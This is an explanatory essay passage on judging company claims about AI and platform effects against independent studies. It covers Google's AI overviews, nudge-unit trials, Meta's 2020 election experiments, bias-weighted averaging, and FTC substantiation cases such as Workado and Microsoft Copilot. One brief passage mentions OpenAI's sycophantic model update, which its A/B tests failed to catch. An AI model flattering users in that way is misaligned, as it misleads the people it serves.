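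The experiment's other null result has received less scrutiny. In a survey at the end, people with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings to their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. This is good evidence that the summaries don't transform people's experience of search, since the survey could detect a large change. People sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. The survey is weak evidence about small conveniences because, as Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert, someone who saved a few seconds on each search might not remember it two weeks later. The headline of *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece by an advocate for publishers who had discussed the paper at a webinar, therefore goes too far in claiming that the overviews "Give Users Nothing".

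Sen said the researchers would take into account any data Google provided but hadn't seen any. On November 20, Radsch was still predicting that Google would try to dismiss the experiment.

### Google's new click reports

On December 1, Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the accompanying claim that 50% of sites that appear in these features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Google search overall. The click-through rate is the share of appearances that lead to a click.

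If half of the sites do better, the other half do the same or worse. The figure also counts small and large sites equally. In a hypothetical example, five small sites each appear 1,000 times in AI features and five large ones each appear 100,000 times. The small sites have a click-through rate of 3% in AI features and 2% in search overall, while the large sites have rates of 1% in AI features and 3% in search overall. Half of the sites do better in AI features, but the combined AI rate for all ten is about 1%, about a third of their rate in search overall.

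Two early checks by outsiders fit that sort of pattern, though neither disproves Google's figure. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that the combined click-through rate for 10 sites was less than half as high from AI features as from web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, also found lower rates from AI features on most of the sites examined, but cautioned that those sites weren't a fair sample of the web.

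The new reports are an improvement because site owners can now check Google's claim against their own numbers. But as Wilson-Beales points out, they can't show how much traffic the AI features have displaced. Neither can Google's statement that these features send billions of clicks to websites every week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) also notes that outsiders can't verify that statement. In the experiment, links inside the overviews supplied only 7% or 8% of the outside clicks on searches that showed an overview. Someone who counted only those clicks would miss the larger number of people who no longer went to websites.

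### Published nudge studies and two complete records

The outside evidence about Google is better than the company's because Google has published almost nothing that readers can check. When an organization makes its whole record available, its evidence can be better than the outside evidence. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, shows this for nudges, which are small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a reminder or a clearer letter.

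Governments had set up "nudge units" to design and test such changes. DellaVigna and Linos obtained every trial run by two of the largest in the United States, 126 in all, covering 23 million people. They compared these with trials in academic journals, taken from two earlier reviews. Most trials measured whether people did something, such as signing up for a program.

| | Average increase in percentage points | Average increase relative to the control group |
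|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 | 33.4% |
| All trials by the two nudge units | 1.4 | 8.0% |

The effect reported in the journals was about six times as large as the one the units found. Part of the gap exists because the academics and the units tested different kinds of nudges on different topics. But DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of it, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 percentage points. The academic trials were also much smaller, which makes the winner's curse worse.

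Linos had previously led research at one of the units, so the comparison wasn't fully independent. The units also had a stake in the result, since their purpose was to show that nudges work. That makes the direction of the result more convincing, because their own trials found far smaller effects than those published in journals.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. Most forecasters expected the units' nudges to work better than they did, but people who worked in nudge units were close to correct, presumably because they had seen many trials fail. Technology company employees who have seen thousands of A/B tests probably have similarly realistic expectations, regardless of what the company says publicly.

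The nudge units' record was the better guide because it was complete and its trials were large, so it doesn't show that an ordinary company figure is more trustworthy than a journal article. But when a company reports a smaller effect from AI than academic studies have found, readers shouldn't assume that it is hiding something, since the academic figure may be inflated.

### An archive of campaigns' own ad tests

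Political campaigns also test their messages privately, and have good reason to keep the results from opponents. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The experiments covered 617 ads from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 survey respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so neither the campaigns nor a journal had filtered it by result.

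The ads differed only slightly in how persuasive they were, but the differences were large enough to matter to a campaign. Hewitt and colleagues tested common theories about which features make an ad persuasive and found that they predicted little. A feature that seemed to help in one year or type of race could not be relied on to help in another.

A partial archive could easily have suggested the opposite. If Swayable had released only a dozen successful ads from one election, readers would probably have found something the ads had in common. They would have needed the failed ads and later tests to learn whether that feature was just as common among the failures or stopped working two years later. Claims that a company has found the formula for persuasive AI-written messages deserve suspicion for the same reason when they rest on a few success stories.

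Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing gives campaigns an advantage because people can't reliably tell in advance which ad will work, and that this advantage is worth most to campaigns that can afford to show the winning ad to millions of voters. This conclusion also suits Swayable, which sells the tests and employed several of the paper's authors. The analysis includes every experiment, so this is less worrying than it would be for a selected case study, but some concern remains because the researchers still chose how to analyse the experiments.

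Respondents saw each ad only because a survey showed it to them. The chatbot experiments had the same problem, and completeness doesn't solve it. The tests are good at comparing ads under survey conditions, but they can't show how many people would watch the same ad on television or whether it would change a vote weeks later.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

Researchers received the campaign archive after the tests were over, but in 2020 Meta let academics help design experiments on Facebook and Instagram before the U.S. presidential election. The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The academics took no pay from Meta, preregistered their analyses and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta paid for the research, and its employees handled the users' raw data.

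Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking of posts with a feed that showed the newest first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

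Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented the experiments' results as further evidence that key features of its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarization. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because changing some adults' feeds for three months would largely miss effects that build up over years or that come from changing what everyone posts.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had access to the project as an outside observer and published an assessment, *Independence by permission* (2023), alongside the papers. It judged the research rigorous and the findings trustworthy, but argued that the arrangement should not be a model for later collaborations. Its objection was that the academics were free to reach their own conclusions, but only within a project that Meta had agreed to and with data that Meta's employees prepared. The academics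 also depended on those employees to learn how the company's systems worked, and could not ask about something they didn't know existed.

A dispute over the feed experiment shows why that matters. Chhandak Bagchi, Filippo Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Science* that, while the experiment was running, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking system to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the changes reduced how much misinformation the control group saw, and the original paper had not accounted for this. Readers might therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal ranking system protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly measured a temporary version.

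This could reverse a finding. In an invented example, untrustworthy sources supply 4% of the posts in the normal ranked feed, 2% in the emergency version and 3% in a chronological feed. A test against the emergency version would show the chronological feed to be worse by 1 percentage point, even though it is better than the normal feed by 1 point.

In their reply, Guess and colleagues stood by the results as an accurate account of what the two feeds did during the study. They pointed to the warning in their original paper that the findings might not apply at other times or to other versions of the ranking system. They are right that the emergency changes don't undo the randomization, since the experiment still validly compares a chronological feed with whatever Facebook was showing everyone else. The criticism applies to using that comparison to draw conclusions about Facebook in an ordinary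 month. It is strongest for the finding about untrustworthy content and weaker for the finding about polarization, although nobody knows what a comparison with the normal ranking system would have shown.

Facebook publicly acknowledged some of its emergency measures in 2020. But only Meta could have provided a dated list of changes to the feed, and outside readers of the paper did not have one. With such a list, anyone could have asked for the results before and after the changes.

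## Deciding how much weight to give each source

After checking the evidence, a reader often has results that disagree. For example, a company may report a very precise figure with little explanation, while a university team reports a rougher figure and explains it fully. A weighted average, with more weight on the result that is likely to be closer to the truth, keeps information that the reader would lose by choosing only one.

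To set the weights, treat each result as the true effect plus a bias plus a chance error. The standard error, σ, measures the chance error. The bias is everything else that separates the result from the answer to the reader's question, such as selective reporting, a sample of the wrong people or a poor proxy metric. Outsiders don't know the bias, but they can judge how large it might be. Call this uncertainty τ. (In the earlier shrinkage formula, τ meant something else, the spread of true effects.) If τ is 2 percentage points, the reader thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the bias is under 2 points in either direction. The weight is

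1 / (σ² + τ²).

In *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, Villner and Bottai (2025) describe a weight of this form as common in meta-analysis, where the second term covers unexplained differences between studies.

In an invented example, a company finds that its shopping assistant raised purchases by 5 percentage points. The standard error is only 0.1, but the company doesn't explain how it chose this result, so the reader sets τ at 2. A university team finds a rise of 2 points with a standard error of 1. Its report is complete but its participants were paid volunteers, so the reader sets τ at 1. The weights are

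company: 1 / (0.1² + 2²) ≈ 0.25

university: 1 / (1² + 1²) = 0.50.

The company's result gets about a third of the total weight, and the combined estimate is 3.0 points. A reader who ignored bias would give the company's result 99% of the weight. If the company discloses everything and the reader can cut the company's τ to 0.5, its share rises to about 88% and the combined estimate rises to 4.7 points.

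Adding users would barely increase the company's share. With 100 times as many, its standard error would fall to 0.01, but its share would rise only from 33.28% to 33.33%. If it discarded 24 of every 25 users, its share would still be 32%. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports an extreme real case from surveys about COVID-19 vaccination in India. One survey had a median of 25,000 responses, but its estimates were typically about as accurate as those from a random sample of two people. A designed survey with about a tenth as many responses did a little better, matching a random sample of nine.

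### Subtracting a bias and counting it once

When the reader knows which way a bias probably runs, they should subtract its likely size before averaging and use τ only for the uncertainty that remains. For example, if selective reporting has probably added about 2 points to the company's figure of 5, the reader enters 3 instead. With τ still at 2, the combined estimate falls from 3.0 points to 2.3.

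Medical researchers have estimated such a correction from data. Some trials of new lung cancer drugs have no control group, so researchers compare the treated patients with patients in ordinary medical records. *A meta-analytic framework to adjust for bias in external control studies* (2021) compares patients in such records with the control groups of past trials, and finds that those in the records tended to die sooner. A useless drug would therefore appear to cut the death rate by about 9%, although the 95% interval runs from an 18% cut to a 1% rise. If a new drug appeared to cut the death rate by 20%, the corrected figure would be about 12%.

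The formula assumes that the biases in different results are unrelated. Ten results from one company, all picked by the same press office, probably share a bias, and averaging them doesn't remove it. A reader should treat them as one source with one τ. The same applies to academic papers that share a research team or a design.

Often there is no outside study to average with. The reader can still compare the company's figure with the usual effects of similar features, by adding τ² to σ² in the shrinkage formula. Suppose the true effects of such features average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The company's 5 points then shrink to

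5 × 1 / (1 + 0.1² + 2²) ≈ 1.0 point.

With full disclosure, and so a τ of 0.5, they would shrink only to 4.0.

### Whether estimates of bias are guesswork

τ is partly a guess, but leaving it out means assuming the bias is zero, which is hard to defend for an unexplained company figure. A reader can try several values. In the shopping example, raising the company's τ from 1 to 4 cuts its share of the weight from 66% to 11% and lowers the combined estimate from 4.0 points to 2.3. If the assistant would be worth its cost at every estimate in that range, the reader doesn't need an exact τ.

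Established methods can also make the guesses more disciplined. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes one in which assessors first write down the question they want to answer and an ideal version of each study. They compare the real study with the ideal one to find flaws in how the researchers carried it out, then compare the ideal one with the question to find differences in the people, the treatment or the outcome. For each possible bias, an assessor marks a range that they judge twice as likely to contain the bias's true size as to miss it. The middle of the range is the amount to subtract from the study's result, and half its width is the uncertainty. If a bias can exaggerate or dilute a real effect but can't create one, they correct for it by dividing instead.

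Turner and colleagues tried this on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women that helps protect their later babies from a blood disease. Only one was a randomized trial. The adjustments shifted the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, though the evidence still strongly favored the injection. The largest study's weight fell the most, and the first set of adjustments nearly doubled its standard error.

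The four assessors, who also wrote the paper, chose their ranges separately and got odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31, where anything below 1 favors the injection. They reached similar conclusions despite disagreeing about individual biases. Outside assessors might have differed more, because these four had already agreed on a list of each study's flaws.

Data can replace some of this judgment. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) used 64 earlier meta-analyses, covering 866 trials, to estimate how much bias to expect from trials with particular flaws. They cite evidence that poor randomization and a lack of blinding exaggerate effects by about 10% on average. For studies without randomization, *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) combines 39 comparisons, each between an experiment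 and an observational study of the same question. Doing the same for companies' A/B tests would require seeing many results that the companies keep private.

Epoch AI, a research organization, has measured the bias in one kind of company claim, scores on public benchmarks. It ran a version of the GPQA science benchmark on eight leading models and compared the results with scores that the developers had reported or endorsed. No model's two scores differed significantly. The developers' scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and Epoch AI's standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points lower to 2.5 points higher. A small τ is therefore reasonable for such scores. But developers know that anyone can rerun a public benchmark, so their accuracy there is weak evidence about internal tests that outsiders can't check.

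If a reader has no idea how biased a result might be, τ is unlimited and the weight falls to zero. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn about the bias in studies without random assignment. Researchers apply the same method to something they know has no effect, so any effect they find must be bias or chance. Amazon, for example, could check whether people who now use its shopping assistant already bought more than other shoppers before the assistant existed. That would reveal any lasting differences between the two groups.

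Wu and colleagues tested their method on data from a large randomized experiment on household water use in Atlanta. When they treated a hundredth of the data as a small experiment, it gave an estimate nearly three times as large as the full experiment's. They then added 99 deliberately biased studies and 99 checks with a known effect of zero, and the new estimate was only about a fifth larger than the full experiment's. The test favored the method because the researchers had built the biased studies and the checks to share the same bias.

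Experiments also need a τ. *RCTs versus Observational Research* criticizes an influential earlier model of this problem for treating experiments and observational studies unevenly, and argues that correcting this weakens the case that experiments are always better.

### Judging a statement without numbers

The weighting formula requires an estimate and a standard error, but claims such as OpenAI's "no impact on consumer trust metrics" include neither. A reader can instead compare how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false.

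Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that ads do no meaningful harm to trust. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The company would announce "no impact" 95% of the time if the ads were harmless and 60% of the time if they were harmful. After the announcement, the probability that they are harmless is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%.

A company's announcement that it found no impact barely changes the reader's mind because the company would probably have made it even if there were harm. Even an honest company could do this. If it tracks four independent metrics, each with a 20% chance of missing the harm, the chance that at least one shows no impact is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The company can then truthfully announce that it found no impact on that metric.

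If the company had publicly committed to a single metric beforehand, it would have only a 20% chance of missing the harm. The same announcement would then raise the probability to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%.

If good news from a company raises a reader's estimate, its absence should lower it. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes this argument about car advertisements. In the example where the company is free to choose its metric, if it ran the test and then said nothing, the chance that the ads were harmless would be only 11%. Silence is less likely than an announcement but changes the estimate more, so the two possible changes cancel out on average.

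A claim also counts only once, however many news outlets repeat it. This matters because readers see some studies more often than others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones, in citations, news coverage and similar measures. They couldn't tell whether company publicity, better data or something else explained the difference.

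### Grades of evidence

Kelly and colleagues recommend that the strength of a causal claim depend on how far others can check it. Their levels start with disclosing the methods, move up to sharing the data and having an independent party verify the work, and end with repeating the study. The table adapts this idea to company claims and adds lower grades for claims that disclose very little.

| What is public | What it justifies |
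|---|---|
| A statement with no figures or method | A small change of mind and a request for details |
| A figure from a comparison without random assignment, or with no stated design | Believing that the pattern exists, but not that the product caused it |
| A randomized test, with its metric, length, group sizes and confidence interval | Believing the likely direction of the effect among the people in the test, and a shrunken version of its size |
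| A randomized test with a plan registered in advance and a list of all related tests and metrics | Taking the size nearly at face value for those people and that metric |
| All of this, plus confirmation from an independent auditor with access to the data and test records | Relying on the result for decisions that are expensive to reverse |
| The same result from an independent team with new data | Applying the result to other people and settings, as far as the new study covers them |

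Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can still get around preregistration by trying several designs in private and then registering the one most likely to give the result it wants. An auditor would therefore need to see the tests that came before the registered one.

Even if an auditor confirms that the company's code produces the published number, a new test could give a different one. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that only about half of published claims showed the same pattern again when researchers collected new data.

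### Internal tests against journal articles

The same study can need a small τ for one question and a large one for another. Villner and Bottai note that medical trials usually have little internal bias but often study patients who differ from those who will receive the treatment. Experiments with paid volunteers have the same weakness when they are used to draw conclusions about a chatbot's ordinary users, but a company's A/B test on its own customers avoids it.

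An internal test should therefore outweigh a journal article when the question is about the product's own users, the test is large and randomized, and the company has published all its related tests. It also helps if the company can count the outcome directly, as it can with purchases. The government nudge units described earlier came close to this standard. In the 2020 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had about a 10% chance of publication. Correcting for this cut the average effect in the academic trials to 3.2 percentage points (standard error 1.9). The units' average was 1.4 points (standard error 0.3). Even if a reader gives the units a τ of 1 point because they tested somewhat different nudges, their record gets 77% of the weight and the combined estimate is 1.8 points.

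A journal article should get more weight than a company's claim when the company doesn't explain how it chose its result, or when the article measures the outcome of interest and the company measures a proxy. In the dispute over Google's AI summaries, outside researchers published a randomized comparison and Google published no figures, so the researchers' evidence deserves far more weight.

Journal articles also vary in how much selection they have been through. A Registered Report is an article that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. Researchers may use Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap is so wide that a Registered Report should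 usually get a much smaller τ than an ordinary article.

### Results that hurt the company

A company rarely admits that its product does harm, and is even less likely to if the product is harmless. Suppose it would make such an admission 10% of the time if the harm were real and 0.5% of the time if it weren't (again, invented figures). A reader who was 50% sure of the harm before the admission should be about 95% sure after it. Myers (1998) applies similar reasoning to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

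US courts treat some damaging statements similarly. A federal rule quoted in a Third Circuit opinion allows certain out-of-court statements by people who can't testify. One condition is that the statement was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) requires courts to apply this test to each remark separately. Readers can do the same with company announcements. In OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, the admission that its A/B tests had missed the problem deserved more weight than the promises to do better.

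A company's interest is hard to work out. An AI company that warns that its model is dangerously persuasive seems to be speaking against its own interest, but the warning may also impress investors and advertisers. A company may also admit a small fault to make its larger claims more believable.

Results that become public through leaks or lawsuits, such as Project Mercury's, also deserve extra weight because the company's press office didn't select them. But leakers and lawyers select what they release too. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that a US court heard about one internal document that said young users "are the best ones" and another that said teenagers are "hooked". These phrases are evidence of what people inside Meta thought, but they don't show how many teenagers were hooked or whether other documents contradicted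 them.

The earlier calculation for useless features also applies to harm, so lawyers who search 100 internal tests of harmless features have a 92% chance of finding at least one statistically significant harm by luck. A reader should correct a leaked result for this selection unless the leak includes the whole set of studies.

### Whether discounting punishes openness

Companies also worry about how outsiders will use their research. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta data analyst testified in Tennessee that the company shouldn't publish its user research. A famous leak had convinced the analyst that the research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". The concern is reasonable when people quote a few words from a long report. But secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders then have only the quoted fragments.

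Readers should assume that a missing detail may hide a serious flaw. This addresses a related objection, that careful readers penalize the wrong companies because a detailed report gives critics flaws to find and a one-sentence claim gives them almost none. This happens if readers subtract credit for every flaw they find and assume that anything left out was fine. Rhodes and colleagues similarly grouped trials with an "unclear" risk of bias with those at high risk, partly because few trials were clearly at high risk.

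Under this rule, disclosure increases the weight given to a company's claims, even when it reveals a problem. If the company in the shopping example published everything, including a dropout problem that left τ at 1 instead of 0.5, its share of the weight would still double from 33% to 66%. But the extra credibility may not persuade a company to publish, because revealing evidence of harm can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, which a competitor that keeps quiet avoids.

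### Decisions that can't wait

Some decisions are too urgent to wait for better evidence. Deciding how likely a claim is to be true is separate from deciding how sure someone needs to be before acting on it. If a safeguard would fully prevent a harm, it is worth adopting when

probability of harm > cost of the safeguard / cost of the harm.

Suppose the safeguard costs $3 million and the harm would cost $10 million. The safeguard is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 30%. In the ads example, the chance of harm was 39% after the company's unexplained announcement, which is high enough to justify the safeguard. With one metric fixed in advance, it was only 17%, which is too low. But if the harm would cost $30 million, the threshold falls to 10% and the safeguard is worthwhile in both cases.

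Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who also worked on the Upworthy archive, proposed a policy along these lines in *Science* in 2025. As the University of Cambridge describes it, policymakers and researchers would set the "minimum viable evidence" needed to start testing remedies for a possible harm. Panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities could choose the level, and would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and wasn't open about its own safety tests. Orben and Matias argue that companies now benefit from delay, and that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research without causal evidence, while also declining to pay for that evidence.

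Testing a remedy requires much less evidence than imposing a permanent ban. If a platform limits notifications for a random group of teenagers, for example, the test can show whether the limit helps and whether the notifications were doing harm. If the limit backfires, it affects only the teenagers in the test, and the platform can remove it. A change for every user needs stronger evidence, especially if it would be hard to undo.

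## What the law requires a company to have before it makes a claim

Readers can rarely see the evidence behind a company's claim, but US law requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. This evidence is called substantiation, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats an advertiser that lacks it as having deceived the public.

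In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that a factual claim about a product implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. A company that makes a claim without good grounds therefore breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. If it advertises in March that a chatbot saves people an hour a day and first tests this in April, a favorable result doesn't undo the violation.

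In practice, a company that makes a claim without enough evidence faces less legal risk if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be, and it says it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that later evidence has proved true.

### How much evidence is enough

The rule comes from a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. According to DGLaw, a law firm, Pfizer had advertised that a sunburn product would anesthetize nerves in sensitive skin. The FTC decided that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim, because buyers shouldn't have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works, as BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts. What counts as reasonable depends on six considerations, now known as the Pfizer factors:

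- the type of claim, since a precise figure needs closer support than a general one
- the type of product
- the harm that a false claim would do
- the benefit to buyers if the claim is true, since too strict a standard could keep useful information from them
- the cost of producing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The cost factor tends to raise the standard for large technology platforms. A clinical trial can take years and cost millions of dollars, but a company that already runs thousands of A/B tests can usually add one more cheaply.

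A different rule applies when an advertiser says or implies that science has settled the matter. Judge Srinivasan explained the difference for a federal appeals court in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015). A claim like "This juice helps your heart" needs a reasonable basis under the Pfizer factors. If the ad names a type of evidence, such as a trial with 1,000 patients, the company must have that evidence. If the ad only calls the product "medically proven", the company needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field. A company can mention a study without claiming proof if it gives enough detail for readers to judge the study.

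POM, which sells pomegranate juice, had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. Its ads promoted a 30% fall in arterial plaque, based on a study that compared ten patients who drank the juice with nine who didn't. Two later randomized trials, with 73 and 289 people, found no significant difference, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning them. POM also promoted a study of erectile dysfunction using only the result from a single unvalidated question, on which the juice's advantage over a placebo fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). It left out the result from the established 15-question measure, which was far from significant (p = 0.72).

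The FTC found POM's ads deceptive partly because they left out contrary results that readers couldn't discover for themselves. Selective reporting can therefore break the law even when every number in the ad is accurate. Softer words like "promising" and "initial" didn't make POM's ads lawful either, because the FTC concluded that such words present a study favorably without warning readers that it is inconclusive.

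### When the law demands a randomized trial

Srinivasan and the other judges upheld an order requiring POM to have at least one randomized trial before claiming that a product treats or prevents a disease. Experts in cardiology and urology had testified that nothing less would establish cause and effect. In an earlier case, the FTC required two well-controlled trials for claims about an arthritis pain cream. The FTC has said that weaker evidence may be enough for claims that don't assert a cause.

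Taken literally, Amazon's statement that shoppers who use its assistant are 60% more likely to buy describes only a correlation. But the FTC holds advertisers responsible for any meaning that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take from an ad. If that many consumers would conclude that the assistant causes the difference, Amazon would need evidence of causation too.

The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* calls for "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims, including claims about apps. A company that advertised a chatbot as a treatment for depression would probably need a randomized trial. For other claims, the FTC often asks for "competent and reliable evidence", without the word "scientific". Qualified people must still have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The main difference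 is that it can include evidence other than formal studies, such as professional expertise.

Neither standard requires peer review, publication or independence from the company. A well-run internal test can satisfy both.

### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text, aimed mainly at marketers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from the students' published tests on academic text and never tested the tool on marketing copy. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

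When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, Chris Mufarrige, who heads its consumer-protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is true only of how well it detected AI-written text. If half of the samples were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model correctly classified 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human-written samples, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Workado's claim was still badly wrong, but the FTC also based its publicity on the most striking number available.

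Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep its test plans and data, its reasons for choosing its metrics, its explanation of why the test data suit how customers use the product, and any studies or complaints that cast doubt on a claim. The order included no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088, according to Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

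In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), Mufarrige described the 53.2% figure as the result of "internal testing", but according to the complaint it came from the students, who had posted it online. Anyone could therefore have compared Workado's advertisement with the evidence behind it, but outsiders can rarely check a platform's claims about its influence this way.

### Later cases

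By August 2026 the FTC had brought 13 cases over misleading AI claims, according to Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026). One was against Air AI, which had advertised software it said could replace human customer-service staff. The FTC alleges that buyers never earned the profits Air AI promised or even recovered what they had paid. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) also finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which it had accused of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

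Customers and competitors can also sue. In May 2026, Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who said it had advertised AI features before they were ready. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on false advertising, and may get a court to stop a campaign before trial. But they have to show that a claim is false or misleading, while the FTC can win by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence.

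Most of these cases concern what a product can do, or whether it exists, rather than how it changes people's behavior. Microsoft's claims about its Copilot assistant are closer to platforms' claims about influence.

### Microsoft's Copilot

The National Advertising Division (NAD) is an industry body that reviews US advertising. Its decisions have no legal force, although regulators and lawyers cite them. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the NAD examined Microsoft's claim that 67% of users "say they are more productive" with Copilot after 6 weeks, as did 70% after 10 weeks and 75% of those who had used it for longer.

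Microsoft's evidence was a survey in which 885 business users of Copilot rated how much they agreed with statements about its benefits. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. NAD replied that the survey measured perceived productivity, and that people who know Copilot is meant to make them productive may answer accordingly. NAD also thought the exact percentages and time periods made the claim look like an objective finding rather than a report of opinions, despite the word "say". It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations.

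Dropouts could also explain the rising percentages, though NAD did not discuss this. If 67 of 100 people say they are more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot, the share among those who remain rises to 75%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

During the review, Microsoft also withdrew several stronger claims, including that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster. NAD therefore never judged the evidence for them, and the withdrawal doesn't show that they were false.

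NAD did accept internal data on another question. Microsoft had left out of its main claims that Copilot could not summarize documents longer than about 80,000 words. Its records showed few complaints about file limits and few failed requests, and NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product. These records are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who have learned that long files don't work will stop trying them. The decision also gives no counts of complaints or failed requests, so readers can't check how few there were.

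In December 2025, NAD reviewed a baby monitor whose maker said its AI could detect crying and laughing. According to the law firm Katten, the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 78% for crying and 89% for laughing, and the detection worked only at certain distances. NAD recommended that the company clearly disclose these limits. The company's internal tests counted against it, which shows why requiring companies to keep such tests can be useful.

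### Applying the standard to OpenAI's claim about trust

If OpenAI's March 2026 statement that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" counts as advertising, it is specific enough to need evidence. An advertiser has to support every reasonable reading of its words. The word "metrics" implies that OpenAI had measured trust and seen no change, so it would need those measurements. Many readers would also conclude that ads don't make people trust ChatGPT less, and OpenAI would need evidence for that too.

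One Pfizer factor supports a lower standard, since a false statement about trust would probably do less harm than a false claim about cancer. Two others support a higher one. OpenAI owns an A/B-testing company and introduced the ads in stages, so a randomized comparison would have cost it little, and specialists in experiments would expect one, with a margin for acceptable loss set in advance. A reasonable basis would therefore probably include a non-inferiority test on a measure that OpenAI had good reason to think reflects trust. A before-and-after comparison of return visits probably wouldn't be enough. This is only a prediction, because the cases above involved other kinds of claims.

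The records that Workado must keep are a good model for what OpenAI's substantiation file should contain:

- the exact wording of the claim, the meanings readers could reasonably take from it, and the date someone checked it against the evidence
- the test plan and any changes to it, with the reasons for choosing the metrics and the margin
- who was eligible, how OpenAI assigned them to groups, how many left, and why they resemble the users the claim covers
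- the evidence that each metric is more than a convenient proxy for trust
- the data and the analysis, including preliminary versions
- the result for every metric, with its confidence interval
- every other test of the same question, including unfavorable and unfinished ones, along with relevant complaints from users
- the version of ChatGPT and the amount of advertising that OpenAI tested, and a date for repeating the test

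Evidence goes out of date, and the Workado order requires it to be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as in quality and quantity. A test from March, when few users saw ads on a given day, can't support a claim about heavier advertising a year later.
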